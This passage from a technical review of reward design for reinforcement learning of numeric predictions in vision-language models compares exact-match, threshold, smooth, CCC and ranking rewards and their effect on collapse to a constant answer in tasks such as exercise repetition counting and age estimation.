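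6. Change the input itself. Keep the question, replace the video with one from another clip and see whether the answer moves toward the new clip's label. The question must stay the same because every PushupBench prompt names the exercise, and a model might guess a typical count from the name alone. A blank video is a useful extra, since it exposes the model's default answer, but it is unlike anything in training and may cause odd behaviour of its own.
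7. If the answers do follow the video, find out what they follow. Split the errors by label, and compare the answers with clip length and any on-screen numbers. Then cut some clips after a known number of repetitions. A model that counts should lower its answer to match, including when the cut removes few frames and the shorter clip still looks much like the original.

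## Do exact-match, threshold or stepped rewards do better than smooth ones?

GRPO reinforces an answer of 10 when it earns more than the other answers in its group, however small its reward. A harsher reward therefore may not stop a policy from always answering 10, even though doing so on the 968 counting clips earns far less under exact match or the stepped reward than under the linear percentage reward.

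Always answering 10 averages only 0.021 under the stepped reward, partly because every bad miss scores −0.3. Adding 0.3 to every reward would raise that average to 0.321 without changing any advantage. If the rewards are rescaled so that the worst answer gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, the average is 0.25.

A model that learns nothing from the video would still do best by always answering 10 under the harsher rewards. Under exact match, this is because 10 is the most common label. Going by the published label counts, 10 is also the best constant answer under the stepped reward, again assuming that no unlisted label is more common than the least common listed one. Its lead over 11 is about 0.01 under the linear percentage reward, at least 0.01 under the rescaled stepped reward and 0.027 under exact match.

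Harsher rewards reduce the number of clips on which an answer of 10 can get a positive advantage. Under exact match, it can do so only on the 103 clips labelled 10. The stepped reward adds the clips labelled 8, 9, 11 or 12, for a total of 369. Under the linear percentage reward, 10 can get a positive advantage on any clip if the other answers are worse. Each positive advantage can make 10 more likely on other videos, so having fewer of them should slow the drift toward 10.

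### The cost in lost signal

The same harshness leaves fewer groups that the model can learn from. The table shows this for groups of four answers on two invented clips. The first clip has 20 repetitions, and the model is equally likely to give any answer from 16 to 24. The second has 40, and the model is equally likely to give any answer from 21 to 29.

| Reward | Always answering 10 on the 968 clips (0–1 scale) | Zero-variance groups, 20 repetitions | Zero-variance groups, 40 repetitions |
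|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.11 | 62% | 100% |
| Threshold (within 2) | 0.38 | 13% | 100% |
| Stepped | 0.25 | 4% | 100% |
| Threshold (within 50%) | at least 0.59 | 100% | 100% |
| Linear percentage | 0.65 | 1% | 0.1% |

On the second clip, every answer is far too low, but 29 is clearly better than 21, and only the linear percentage reward reflects that. The 50% threshold gives every answer on both clips the full reward, so it fails for the opposite reason to exact match. It also rewards a constant answer generously, so it has the drawbacks of both harsh and smooth rewards.

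The untrained video counter had an exact-match rate of 8.2% on PushupBench. If it had the same chance of being right on every training clip, about 71% of its groups of four would contain no correct answer. This helps explain why the linear percentage reward could reach the highest R² in the three-reward comparison despite its early collapse.

### Results for crowds and generated images

In *CrowdVLM-R1*, Wang and colleagues compared the 50% threshold with their sloped reward, which has the same cut-off but gives more for closer answers. They used GRPO, with eight answers per image, to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, on 3,803 images of sheep, video-game characters, pedestrians, wheat heads and cars. The table gives the average error on 600 test images, including 100 of manatees, which were not in the training images.

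| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 29.89 | 27.52 |
| GRPO, 50% threshold | 32.44 | 38.81 |
| GRPO, sloped with cut-off | 25.16 | 24.07 |

GRPO did worse than supervised training with the threshold reward and better with the sloped reward. In the five trained categories, the larger model's error on images with more than 50 objects was 83.0 with the threshold and 50.8 with the slope. On images with up to 20 objects, its error was 3.4 with the threshold and 2.4 with the slope. On the manatees, the sloped reward had no clear advantage over supervised training.

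The paper's "0/1" reward is a threshold far looser than exact match. Both rewards are also zero for errors of 50% or more. The experiment therefore shows that varying the reward with the size of the error helps for answers near the label, but not that it helps for all answers.

Wang and colleagues describe the predictions of their best model as "concentrated", with less variation than the true counts. The predictions were still far from constant. Their correlation with the labels was 0.97 and their R² was 0.88, which together imply a standard deviation at least 74% of the labels'. The data also favoured varied answers over a constant one. Training counts ran from 1 to 3,546, and the type of object was a strong clue to the count, with sheep images averaging 31 objects and video-game images 326. The exercise clips had a much narrower range of labels and no such easy clue.

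In *T2I-Eval-R1*, Ma, Lan and colleagues (2025) compared a smooth reward with a true binary one. They used GRPO to train a model on 36,000 examples to score AI-generated images from 0 to 10. The smooth reward was 1 − 2 × |error| / 10, which ranges from 1 for a correct score to −1 for a ten-point error. The binary reward was 1 for a correct score and 0 otherwise.

The smooth reward gave a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.587 for overall quality, compared with 0.473 for the binary reward. The 0.587 seems to come from a version with extra training, and the paper gives 0.581 for the basic version. On a separate test of how faithfully images matched their descriptions, the correlations were 0.690 for the smooth reward and 0.610 for the binary one. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to tell whether either model's scores bunched together.

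The gap nearly vanished when the task was to decide which of two images was better. Accuracy was 66.1% with the smooth reward and 65.2% with the binary one. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because a comparison has only three possible outcomes (either image wins, or they tie), so a model is often exactly right and the binary reward seldom leaves it without a signal.

### What a single threshold costs

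A threshold makes most sense when small differences between labels mean little. In image-quality assessment, for instance, the label is an average of several people's ratings, and Q-Insight uses a fixed threshold. *MR-IQA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a "continuous numerical reward", but only the scores are continuous, since each answer earns either the full reward or none.

A policy that gives every image the same rating can also earn the full reward often under a fixed threshold. If the ratings are normally distributed and the permitted error is half their standard deviation, always answering the mean earns the full reward on 38% of images. If the permitted error is one standard deviation, that rises to 68%.

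*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) explains another drawback of thresholds. In one of its tasks, a model draws a box around an object in a photograph, and the reward is the area shared by the drawn box and the true box, divided by the total area the two cover. If only a perfect overlap counts as success, the model may never succeed. A lower threshold makes success more common, but a box that passes it earns nothing extra for being more accurate. The resulting policy can do well at the chosen threshold and poorly at stricter ones. Similarly, if a counting task accepted any answer within two of the correct count, a model that always counted two too few would get full reward and have nothing left to learn from it.

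### Rewarding the expected score

A smooth reward does not always beat exact match. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to score other models' answers from 1 to 5. The table gives a seven-billion-parameter model's average Pearson correlation with reference scores on four benchmarks. All three kinds of reinforcement learning started from the same supervised model, trained with TRACT, and compared each answer with the average of the others in its group.

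| Training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 0.632 |
| Exact match | 0.641 |
| Negative squared error of the most likely score | 0.634 |
| REAL | 0.679 |

The paper reports that exact-match training caused a "collapse in correlation metrics", but these averages do not show one, because exact match ended slightly above the starting point. The loss is clearer on one conversation benchmark, where a Qwen3 model trained with exact match scored 0.495, against 0.541 and 0.558 for two supervised versions. The published figures are better evidence of stagnation than of collapse.

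Squared error did no better because the starting model was already good. If the label is 5 and every sampled answer is 5, all the rewards are equal, whether the model gave that score a probability of 0.8 or 0.9. REAL therefore scores the model's probabilities instead of its final choice. It first calculates the expected score,

ŷ = Σ k × π(k | x, c),

where π(k | x, c) is the probability of the digit k given the input x and the reasoning c. The reward is then

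r = −(ŷ − y)² + λ log π(y | x, c).

The second term, whose weight λ is normally 1, favours a high probability on the correct score. Suppose the label is 5 and the model splits its probability between 4 and 5. A probability of 0.9 on 5 gives an expected score of 4.9 and a squared error of 0.01, while a probability of 0.8 gives 4.8 and 0.04. Two pieces of reasoning that end in the same answer can therefore receive different rewards.

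This reward depends directly on the model's parameters, so its gradient has two parts:

r × ∇ log π(c | x) + ∇r.

The first part is an ordinary policy gradient, which makes reasoning more likely if it leads to a good expected score. The second part differentiates the reward through the predicted number. For the squared error it is −2(ŷ − y)∇ŷ, which raises the expected score ŷ when it is below y and lowers it when it is above. In practice, Zhang and colleagues sample 16 pieces of reasoning per input, replace r in the first part with a normalised advantage, and give the second part a weight of only 0.01.

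The direct gradient contributed little, since the correlation was still 0.673 without it. Most of the gain must therefore come from reinforcing reasoning according to the model's probabilities. Group size mattered more, as the correlation was 0.637 with four samples instead of 16.

However, the direct gradient could help a counter that has nearly collapsed. Suppose a clip shows 30 repetitions and the model answers 10 with probability 0.99 and 14 otherwise. Most groups of four then contain only 10s and give no signal. The direct gradient would push the model towards 14 every time, though it would shrink to zero as the probability of 10 approached 1. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Their formula also covers only single digits, although they suggest rescaling wider ranges to fit.

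### What the correlation lemma assumes

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the best predictor under squared error has the highest possible Pearson correlation. Let μ be the average label given the input and the reasoning. Squared error is lowest when ŷ = μ. The correlation can be written as

corr(ŷ, y) = corr(ŷ, μ) × σ_μ / σ_y,

where σ_μ and σ_y are the standard deviations of μ and of the labels. The last factor does not depend on the predictions. The first is at most 1, and it reaches 1 whenever ŷ = aμ + b with a positive a. The choice ŷ = μ meets that condition, so it maximises the correlation too.

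The proof assumes that μ varies. If the input contains no usable information, μ equals the overall mean label for every input, so the best prediction under squared error is a constant and its correlation is undefined. The lemma therefore does not cover the case where a constant answer is optimal. It also describes only the optimum, which training may not reach.

The lemma also does not cover every smooth reward. In the earlier example, the two exercises have the same median count, 10, but different means. A model that recognises the exercise could therefore achieve a positive correlation, but a constant prediction of 10 would still score best under absolute error.

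Chen and colleagues' method, GenRe², supplements reinforcement learning on the complete number with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from detailed expert feedback on them. This addresses a weakness of GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage even though a wrong first digit usually matters more than a wrong last one. They report that GenRe² predicts values in data tables, measures of code performance and quality scores for model responses better than token-level training does. In principle, the model could still learn from the expert feedback when all the rewards in a group are equal.

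### Many thresholds instead of one

*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) turns one graded reward into a series of yes-or-no rewards. If a judge scores answers from 1 to K, an answer gets one reward for scoring at least 1, another for scoring at least 2, and so on up to K. The method calculates a separate advantage for each threshold, normally dividing by the standard deviation at that threshold, and adds the advantages together.

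The method aims to limit the damage from unreliable judges. When one language model scored the same sets of answers 16 times, the median agreement between its rankings was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Across two models and three benchmarks of factual accuracy, conversation and instruction following, the method raised average scores by 1.2% to 3.3% compared with the usual calculations.

Patel and colleagues split a judge's reward, not a predicted number, but the method could also split a numeric reward into levels. Their objective shows what would happen to the best constant. With division by the standard deviation and no extra weights, it is

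(2/π) × Σ Δ_m × arcsin(√P_m),

averaged over inputs. P_m is the probability of reaching level m, and Δ_m is the gap between that level and the one below. A constant answer reaches each level with probability 1 or 0. Since arcsin(1) is π/2, each level it reaches adds Δ_m, and the sum is simply its reward minus the lowest possible reward. The constant with the highest average reward is therefore still the best.

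The split does change how normalisation affects the route to that constant. In a group with two different answers, each threshold between their rewards adds the same amount to the better answer's advantage. A gap of five levels therefore counts five times as much as a gap of one, whereas ordinary GRPO treats them alike. With many fine levels, the default answer on the counting clips should move toward 10, the best constant, instead of 12 or 13. In this respect, the method resembles removing the division. The versions Patel and colleagues tested also give higher levels more weight, which could shift the best constant toward the most common label.

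Tail-likelihood training uses every possible threshold and has a different effect on constants. For rewards between 0 and 1, it maximises

∫₀¹ log P(r > τ) dτ,

the average logarithm of the probability that an answer's reward exceeds a threshold τ. The logarithm gives most weight to levels that the model rarely reaches. In practice, the answers that clear each threshold share its credit equally. For the earlier group of 10, 16, 18 and 25 on a video of 20 squats, the advantages are −0.100, +0.008, +0.108 and −0.017. The best answer, 18, gets almost all the positive weight. Under GRPO, 16 got more than a third as much as 18.

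A constant answer has no chance of exceeding its own reward, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so under the full objective a model that ignores its input does better by varying its answers than by repeating one. Small groups weaken this effect but do not always remove it. With groups of four and the labels 6, 7, 10, 24 and 24, for example, a policy that always answers 7 would improve its objective by occasionally answering 24, even though its average reward would fall. Such a policy still ignores the video, but its varied answers keep producing a signal it could use to learn to tell videos apart.

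In the box-drawing task, the tail-likelihood method of Ramasubramanian and colleagues got better results with groups of 16 than GRPO did with groups of 1,024. Their closest parallel to collapse is an experiment in which a language model rewrote slow programs. The reward was the speed-up factor for a correct rewrite, 0 for an incorrect one and 1 for a copy of the original. At the start, only 2.1% of rewrites were both correct and faster. Over three runs, models trained with GRPO ended up copying, with an average reward just under 1, while the tail-likelihood method reached 2.92. Copying is not a degenerate policy as defined here, because the output changes with the input, but it shows how GRPO can converge on a safe, moderate reward. The tail-likelihood method has not been tested on counting.

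### When a smooth reward is the better choice

A smooth reward is usually the better choice when near misses have real value and exact answers are rare. Sampling from the model before training can show how rare they are. With groups of four, the model needs to be exactly right about 16% of the time for exact match to give a signal in half the groups. Larger groups lower that requirement but require more computation.

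Exact match is more suitable when the model already predicts the exact label often, or when a near miss is wrong, as in most mathematics problems. A threshold is reasonable if its width reflects the uncertainty in the labels, but a loose one can stop rewarding improvement. Keeping the reward sloped inside the cut-off, as in the crowd-counting experiment, avoids that problem.

A smooth reward is hardest to justify when the labels lie close together and the model can extract little from the input. A constant answer then earns a high reward, and few of the model's other answers earn more. Exact match would slow the drift toward that constant, but it would also give the model very little signal for learning the task.

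## Can rewards that compare predictions across inputs prevent collapse?

A pointwise reward compares each answer only with its own label, so an answer of 10 gets the same reward whether the model answered 10 for every other video or for none. A batch-level reward also depends on the predictions and labels for other inputs, so it can favour answers that differ where the labels differ.

Researchers who grade essays by computer have long evaluated their systems this way. Their usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares predicted and human grades, corrects for chance agreement and penalises each error in proportion to its square. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) explains that kappa is used because assigning every essay the mean or most frequent grade can reach an accuracy of 60% or more but gives a kappa of 0.

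Such a measure is harder to use as a reward. One kappa for a whole batch gives every sample the same reward, and *Autoregressive Multi-trait Essay Scoring via Reinforcement Learning with Scoring-aware Multiple Rewards* (2024) warns that this may make training unstable. Under GRPO it could stop training altogether, because if all the answers in a group share one batch score, every advantage is 0.

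### How CCC-GRPO scores an answer

Du and colleagues proposed a way around this in May 2026. Their method, CCC-GRPO, puts one sampled answer at a time into the batch and scores the result with CCC, the agreement measure that is 1 for perfect predictions. A training step works as follows:

1. Sample several answers for each input in the batch. The researchers normally used four answers and a batch size of 16.
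2. Calculate the mean answer for each input.
3. Take one sampled answer and list it alongside the mean answers for all the other inputs.
4. Calculate the CCC between this list and the labels. The result is the reward for that one answer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every sampled answer, then calculate advantages within each group as usual.

Within a group, the lists differ in only one entry, so any difference in reward comes from the answers to that input. Using means also avoids having to compare every combination of answers. With 16 inputs and four answers each, there are more than a billion ways to combine one answer with individual answers to the other 15.

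A constant answer has zero covariance with the labels, so it earns 0. Du and colleagues give this as a reason why their reward resists collapse. But four identical answers produce no learning signal whatever they earn, so a fully collapsed policy would stay collapsed under CCC-GRPO too. Before full collapse, the outcome depends on which deviations from the constant answer earn more than 0.

### One different answer in a collapsed batch

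The following calculation is not in the paper. A batch contains three videos, labelled 6, 10 and 24, and the model always answers 7, except for one sampled answer of 10 to one of the videos. The table shows how much more that 10 earns than a 7 would.

| Label of the video | Linear percentage reward | CCC reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 10 | +0.30 | −0.07 |
| 24 | +0.125 | +0.24 |

For the video labelled 24, the list of predictions is 7, 7, 10. Its covariance with the labels is 10.67. The variances of the predictions and labels are 2 and 59.56, and the squared difference between their means is 28.44, so the CCC is 2 × 10.67 / 90 = 0.24.

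When all the other predictions are equal, the sign of the reward depends only on the covariance:

covariance = d × (y − ȳ) / B,

where d is how far the new answer lies above the others, y is the video's label, ȳ is the mean label in the batch and B is the number of inputs. A higher answer gains if the label is above the batch mean, which is 13.3 here, and loses if it is below.

CCC can lead a policy out of a near-collapse because it favours higher answers for long sets and lower answers for short ones, which pushes the answers apart. The linear percentage reward favours 10 over 7 on two of the three videos, so it may simply replace one constant answer with another.

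The middle row shows the drawback. For the video labelled 10, the correct answer, 10, earns less than the wrong answer, 7, and an answer of 4 would earn +0.06, more than either. This happens because the reward compares the whole list of predictions with the labels. While the other predictions are still bunched together, raising the prediction for a below-average label makes the list fit worse. Once the model answers the other two videos correctly, the problem disappears, and 10 earns 1.00 against 0.98 for 7.

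The reward for an answer also depends on which other inputs are in the batch. If the other two labels were 6 and 8, the label 10 would be above the mean, and the same correct answer would earn a positive reward.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also affects whether CCC rewards shift a default answer shared by all videos. The three CCC rewards in the table add up to 0, so without the division they have no overall effect on the default and can only teach the model to tell the videos apart. With the division, in groups of three 7s and one 10, the advantages of the 10 become −1.73, −1.73 and +1.73. Their sum is negative, so the default moves away from 10. If the model cannot distinguish the videos, the default should therefore drift downward when a few very long sets pull the mean above most of the labels.

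Du and colleagues also tried their reward with Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that omits this division. The average error in predicting age was 5.73 years, compared with 5.52 for ordinary GRPO. The small difference suggests that the drift was not a serious problem on that task, but a face contains many clues to a person's age, so a shared default probably mattered little.

### Tests on faces, film posters and X-rays

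The experiments used the three- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on four tasks with many examples of some labels and few of others. The models had to answer with only a number and no reasoning. In AgeDB, which has 12,208 training photographs of faces, the most common age has 353 examples and the rarest has one. The test sets are approximately balanced, so rare labels count for much more in testing than in training.

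The table gives average errors for the smaller model. "Common" labels have more than 100 training examples and "rare" ones fewer than 20. The pointwise reward is based on absolute error.

| Task | Labels | Untrained | Supervised | Pointwise reward | CCC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from a face (AgeDB), years | All | 13.40 | 6.37 | 5.85 | 5.52 |
| | Common | 15.56 | 5.78 | 5.48 | 5.42 |
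| | Rare | 7.22 | 8.36 | 7.58 | 6.40 |
| Film rating from a poster (IMDB-Movie), 0–100 | All | 13.63 | 7.44 | 7.42 | 6.89 |
| | Common | 14.17 | 4.87 | 5.06 | 5.60 |
| | Rare | 18.99 | 21.51 | 21.14 | 16.35 |
| Bone age from an X-ray, months | All | 95.36 | 18.60 | 15.45 | 14.22 |
| | Common | 112.61 | 17.53 | 14.87 | 14.15 |
| | Rare | 79.98 | 21.86 | 17.42 | 14.35 |

The CCC reward gave lower overall errors than the pointwise reward on all three tasks and on IMDB-WIKI, a larger set of faces (6.71 against 7.17). The advantage was greatest on rare labels. The larger model showed the same pattern, with smaller gains on faces and posters and a slightly bigger one on X-rays. The tables give one result per method and no spread over repeated runs, so the consistency across tasks is better evidence than any single difference.

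The pointwise reward did not cause a complete collapse in these experiments. If the test ages were spread evenly from 0 to 100, always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 years, while the pointwise model's was 5.85 years. If bone ages were spread evenly from 0 to 216 months, the best constant answer would give an average error of 54 months, while the pointwise model's was 15.45 months. The results therefore show that CCC can reduce a pull toward common labels, but they do not show that it can stop a policy from giving the answer "10" for 99% of videos.

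That pull is visible in the results for rare labels. On faces and posters, the untrained model had a lower error on these labels than the model trained with the pointwise reward, although its overall error was about twice as high. The poster results are the hardest to interpret, because a poster may contain little information about a film's rating, which would justify some shrinkage. The tables contain only error sizes, and distinguishing justified shrinkage from a nearly constant policy would require the correlation or spread of the predictions.

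On posters, the CCC reward also raised the error on common ratings from 5.06 to 5.60. Du and colleagues accept this increase in exchange for better predictions for rare labels. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on where the model will be used. Based on the published errors, the pointwise model would have the lower average error if more than about 90% of the films had common ratings and the rest had rare ones. If the rest had moderately common ratings instead, the threshold would be 82%.

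On the X-rays, the geometric mean of the errors for common bone ages rose from 2.13 to 4.17 months, although the ordinary average fell slightly. A geometric mean depends on ratios, so doubling an error from half a month to one month raises it as much as doubling one from 20 months to 40. The CCC model most likely made fewer large mistakes but also gave fewer nearly exact answers. Du and colleagues instead attribute the rise to a few cases with large errors.

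Batch size had little effect on overall error within the range they tested. As it increased from 16 to 32, the overall error on AgeDB stayed between 5.52 and 5.56 years, though the error on rare ages fell from 6.40 to 5.98. They didn't test batches smaller than 16, where a reward based on means and variances should be least reliable.

### Adding a pointwise reward

Combining CCC with a reward for accuracy seems natural, because CCC can penalise a correct answer while the batch's predictions are still close together. *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) does something similar with GRPO, using a reward that adds negative squared error to kappa. It calculates kappa over a sliding window of recent outputs to make the reward steadier.

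Emotion recognition researchers have trained with CCC for years, usually by minimising 1 − CCC directly, as in *United we stand, Divided we fall* (2025). *Transformer for Emotion Recognition* (2018) adds a quarter of 1 − CCC to squared error, and the researchers found that this improved both the results and their reproducibility between runs. However, such a term does not always prevent collapse, as Tchuindjo and Khattab's NeoBERT model showed.

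In the three-video batch, when the linear percentage reward is added to CCC with equal weight, the reward for answering 10 minus the reward for answering 7 is −0.66, +0.23 and +0.36 before normalisation. The correct answer now gets the higher reward on the video labelled 10. But the signs are the same as for the linear percentage reward alone, so normalisation cancels the effect of CCC in a group with only two different answers. CCC would need more than four times the weight of the linear percentage reward to change the outcome for that video. In groups with more varied answers, a smaller weight could have an effect.

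Du and colleagues found that adding CCC to the pointwise reward on AgeDB cut the error on rare ages from 7.58 to 6.12 years, slightly better than CCC alone (6.40). The geometric mean of all errors was 1.68, slightly worse than CCC alone (1.63). Overall, the combination performed about as well as CCC alone on this task.

### Rewarding only the order

A ranking reward has no numerical target and depends only on whether the model orders inputs correctly. In *VisualQuality-R1*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) designed one for a model that rates the quality of photographs from 1 to 5. They argue that people judge quality by comparison, and that different datasets use different scales.

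The model rates each image six times. To score one rating q of image i, the method compares it with the mean rating of every other image j in the batch and turns the difference into a probability:

p = Φ((q − mean_j) / √(variance_i + variance_j + γ)).

The variances are those of each image's sampled ratings, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and γ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A difference of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a large positive difference gives p near 1. This is the Thurstone model, a classic model of comparisons between uncertain quantities.

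The reward for comparing image i with image j is √p if people rated i higher and √(1 − p) if they rated it lower. If they rated the two equally, the reward is highest at p = 0.5. The final reward is the average over all the other images. *Multi-Granularity Reasoning for Image Quality Assessment via Attribute-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) extends the method by making the comparison separately for several attributes of an image.

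A policy that gives every image the same rating has p = 0.5 in every comparison, so it earns about 0.71 out of 1 when there are no ties. CCC would give it 0. But both rewards push a nearly collapsed policy in the same direction. In the three-video batch, when a group contains three 7s and one 10, the 10 earns 0.56 less than a 7 on the video labelled 6, 0.14 less on the one labelled 10 and 0.28 more on the one labelled 24. After normalisation, the advantages are identical to those under CCC.

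The two rewards differ once the answers have spread out. Under the ranking reward, adding 5 to every prediction doesn't change the differences between them. Multiplying every prediction by 3 triples both the differences and the standard deviations, so p stays the same apart from the effect of γ. A model that counts every repetition twice therefore gets as much reward as one that counts correctly. The ranking reward doesn't fix the scale or the offset, so the model must get them from its earlier training, the wording of the prompt or a drift penalty.

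That freedom can be useful for image quality. When Wu and colleagues added a second dataset with a different scale, their method's average rank correlation over eight test sets rose from 0.777 to 0.791. The average for Q-Insight, which uses a threshold reward, fell from 0.766 to 0.759.

The ranking reward has a serious weakness when the targets are ages or bone measurements. Du and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter model with it and got average errors of 9.35 years on AgeDB, compared with 5.85 for the pointwise reward, 24.43 points on film ratings, compared with 7.42, and 39.13 months on bone age, compared with 15.45. On film ratings, the ranking reward did worse than no training. However, its error on rare ages was 6.83 years, lower than the pointwise model's 7.58, which fits the idea that comparing inputs counteracts the pull toward common labels. The test was also somewhat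 unfair to the ranking method, which was designed for ratings from 1 to 5 and is usually judged by correlation.

In another experiment, the researchers separated the effect of comparing inputs from the effect of CCC's formula by using Spearman correlation, a rank correlation, as the reward across the batch. The error on rare ages was 5.37 years, lower than the 6.40 for CCC. But the geometric mean of all errors was higher, at 2.52 compared with 1.63 for CCC, and they report worse accuracy on common ages.

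Comparing predictions across inputs therefore seems to be enough to produce the gain on rare labels, as Du and colleagues conclude, and CCC is not required. CCC's terms for spread and mean help keep predictions accurate where there are many examples.

### Rewarding the size of the gaps

*MR-IQA*, by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind PushupBench), offers a compromise between ranking and regression. It rewards the model for correctly predicting the gap between two images' ratings. If people rated one image 0.4 higher than another, the model should also rate it 0.4 higher.

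They start from an identity for the squared error over N images:

Σ (ŷ_i − y_i)² = (1/N) × Σ (error in each gap)² + N × bias²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of images and bias is the mean prediction minus the mean label. Ordinary regression penalises both parts. MR-IQA keeps the errors in the gaps and drops the bias, on the grounds that the average rating is often a peculiarity of one dataset. The reward for one comparison is exp(−z²/2), where z is the error in the gap, and the method averages this over the other images in the batch. Tripling every prediction now lowers the reward for a correct model, but adding the same number to every prediction still changes nothing.

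The formula would need rescaling for exercise counts. With gap errors of 11 or 15 repetitions, the reward is practically 0, so answers of 10 and 7 would earn almost the same on the video labelled 24. Dividing the gap errors by 10 repetitions fixes this. In the three-video batch, an answer of 10 then earns 0.11 less than an answer of 7 on the video labelled 6, 0.03 less on the one labelled 10 and 0.15 more on the one labelled 24. These differences have the same signs as under CCC, and the correct answer again earns less than the 7 on the video labelled 10.

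In the MR-IQA experiments, the researchers trained models on 7,046 photographs and tested them on six datasets. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with human ratings. The threshold reward comes from Q-Insight and the ranking reward from VisualQuality-R1.

| Model | Untrained | Threshold reward | Ranking reward | Gap reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.696 | 0.817 | 0.776 | 0.831 |
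| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.770 | 0.801 | 0.791 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.750 | 0.801 | 0.743 | 0.815 |

The gap reward gave the best results with all three models, though by only 0.014 to 0.022 and with a single random seed. The ranking reward did worse than the threshold reward here, but the two were within about 0.013 of each other on rank correlation. This is expected of a reward that trains the model on the order of the images but not the distances between them.

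In two pairs of images that Li and colleagues chose as illustrations, MR-IQA, the model trained with the gap reward, matched the difference between people's ratings more closely than the ratings themselves. People rated the first pair 3.75 and 3.35. The model trained with the threshold reward rated both images 3.67, while MR-IQA rated them 4.00 and 3.60, which is exactly the right gap. People rated a pair from another dataset 2.96 and 2.32. The threshold model rated both 3.83, and MR-IQA rated them 4.10 and 3.50, so its gap was nearly right but both ratings were more than a point too high. Correlation ignores a constant offset like this, but a repetition counter with the same fault would be wrong on every video.

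### Widening a compressed range of scores

In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with a model whose ratings were bunched together before any reinforcement learning. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to rate 240 generated videos from 1 to 5. Its average rating was 4.75, about 1.1 above the human average, with a standard deviation of only 0.20. Of 240 pairs of videos, 182 had tied ratings.

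Much of this bunching came from how the model wrote its answer. When the researchers calculated an expected rating from the token probabilities, as in REAL, only one pair was still tied. The model had slight preferences between videos that its written ratings did not show. Also giving it explicit criteria raised the standard deviation of the expected ratings from 0.26 to 0.47.

They then trained the model with GRPO on 480 pairs of videos. The preference reward rises as the model rates the video people preferred further above the other one. A model could increase this reward by exaggerating every difference, so Tang and colleagues added a separate loss that penalises any departure from the gap between the human ratings. In the second stage of training, only this loss updates the scoring directly, while the preference reward trains the model to write better criteria.

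| Measure on 240 videos | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of ratings | 0.457 | 1.332 |
| Average rating minus human average | +0.610 | +0.164 |
| Pearson correlation with human ratings | 0.240 | 0.505 |

The higher correlation shows that the wider range was not just random variation, but the model now spread its ratings too widely. Squared error is lowest when the standard deviation of the model's ratings equals that of the human ratings multiplied by the correlation, here 0.505. On a scale from 1 to 5 with this human average, the human ratings' standard deviation cannot exceed 1.9, so the model's should be below 1. By the published figures, training reduced the squared error only if the human ratings had a standard deviation above about 1.08.

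The evidence *RewardVerse* provides for numeric rewards under GRPO is indirect because its method reads ratings from probabilities and learns from pairs. A video counter could similarly give slightly more probability to high numbers for long sets while still writing "10" every time. Comparing expected counts across videos would then give a training signal even when all the sampled answers were the same, but neither Tang and colleagues nor the PushupBench team tested this.

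## Do rebalancing the labels or rewarding spread prevent collapse?

If a policy settles on 10 partly because 10 is the most common label, one remedy is to remove the clips with that label, as Li and colleagues did for their final training set. A constant answer of 10 is then never exactly right in training, but under the linear percentage reward it still earns 0.89 on a clip labelled 9 and 0.91 on a clip labelled 11. Removing just the clips labelled 10 would therefore lower its average reward only from 0.651 to about 0.61. Also removing the clips labelled 9 and 11 would lower it to 0.55, but a quarter of the original 968 clips would be lost.

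Removing the clips labelled 10 could affect training more than these averages suggest. If each clip counts equally in a comparison between two answers, as the earlier argument about normalisation implies, every clip labelled 10 adds one to the count for 10 against any other number. By the published label counts, roughly 510 clips in the original data favour 10 over 15, and roughly 460 favour 15. Without the clips labelled 10, roughly 405 favour 10 and 460 favour 15. But more clips would still favour 10 over any answer below 10 or from 17 upward, so a policy that mostly samples those numbers would still drift toward 10.

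Removal also has a drawback. About one in ten PushupBench clips shows exactly 10 repetitions, but the model is never trained on a clip for which 10 is the correct answer. On clips labelled 9 or 11, training favours the exact answer over 10. The model could therefore learn to avoid 10, and its accuracy on the 10-repetition test clips would show whether it had.

### Even labels still have a best constant

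Suppose a training set has equally many clips for every count from 6 to 30, so a constant answer is exactly right for at most 4% of them. Under the linear percentage reward, always answering 15 still earns 0.61 on average, and always answering 10 earns 0.57. If the counts run evenly from 6 to 60, the best constant is about 30 and earns 0.55. If the counts are spread evenly over a range of any width, always answering half the highest count earns at least half of the full reward on average.

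Balancing therefore greatly reduces the reward for a constant answer under exact match, but only slightly under a smooth reward. *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts* (2026) uses GRPO with a smooth reward on filtered, balanced data to train a model that scores how well a voice suits its context. The reward is exp(−|error|) plus a similar term for the difference between the predicted and true scores after both are rounded down to whole numbers. If the true scores were spread evenly from 0 to 5, always answering 2.5 would earn 38% of the maximum.

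Exact balance can also be impractical. The rarest age in the AgeDB face data has a single training photograph, so showing every age equally often would mean either discarding most of the data or repeating that photograph hundreds of times.

### Giving rare and difficult prompts more weight

Developers can instead keep the data as it is and enlarge the updates from rare examples. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, multiply every reward in a group by two weights:

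domain weight = log(1 + 1/p),

difficulty weight = 1 / (average reward in the group + ε).

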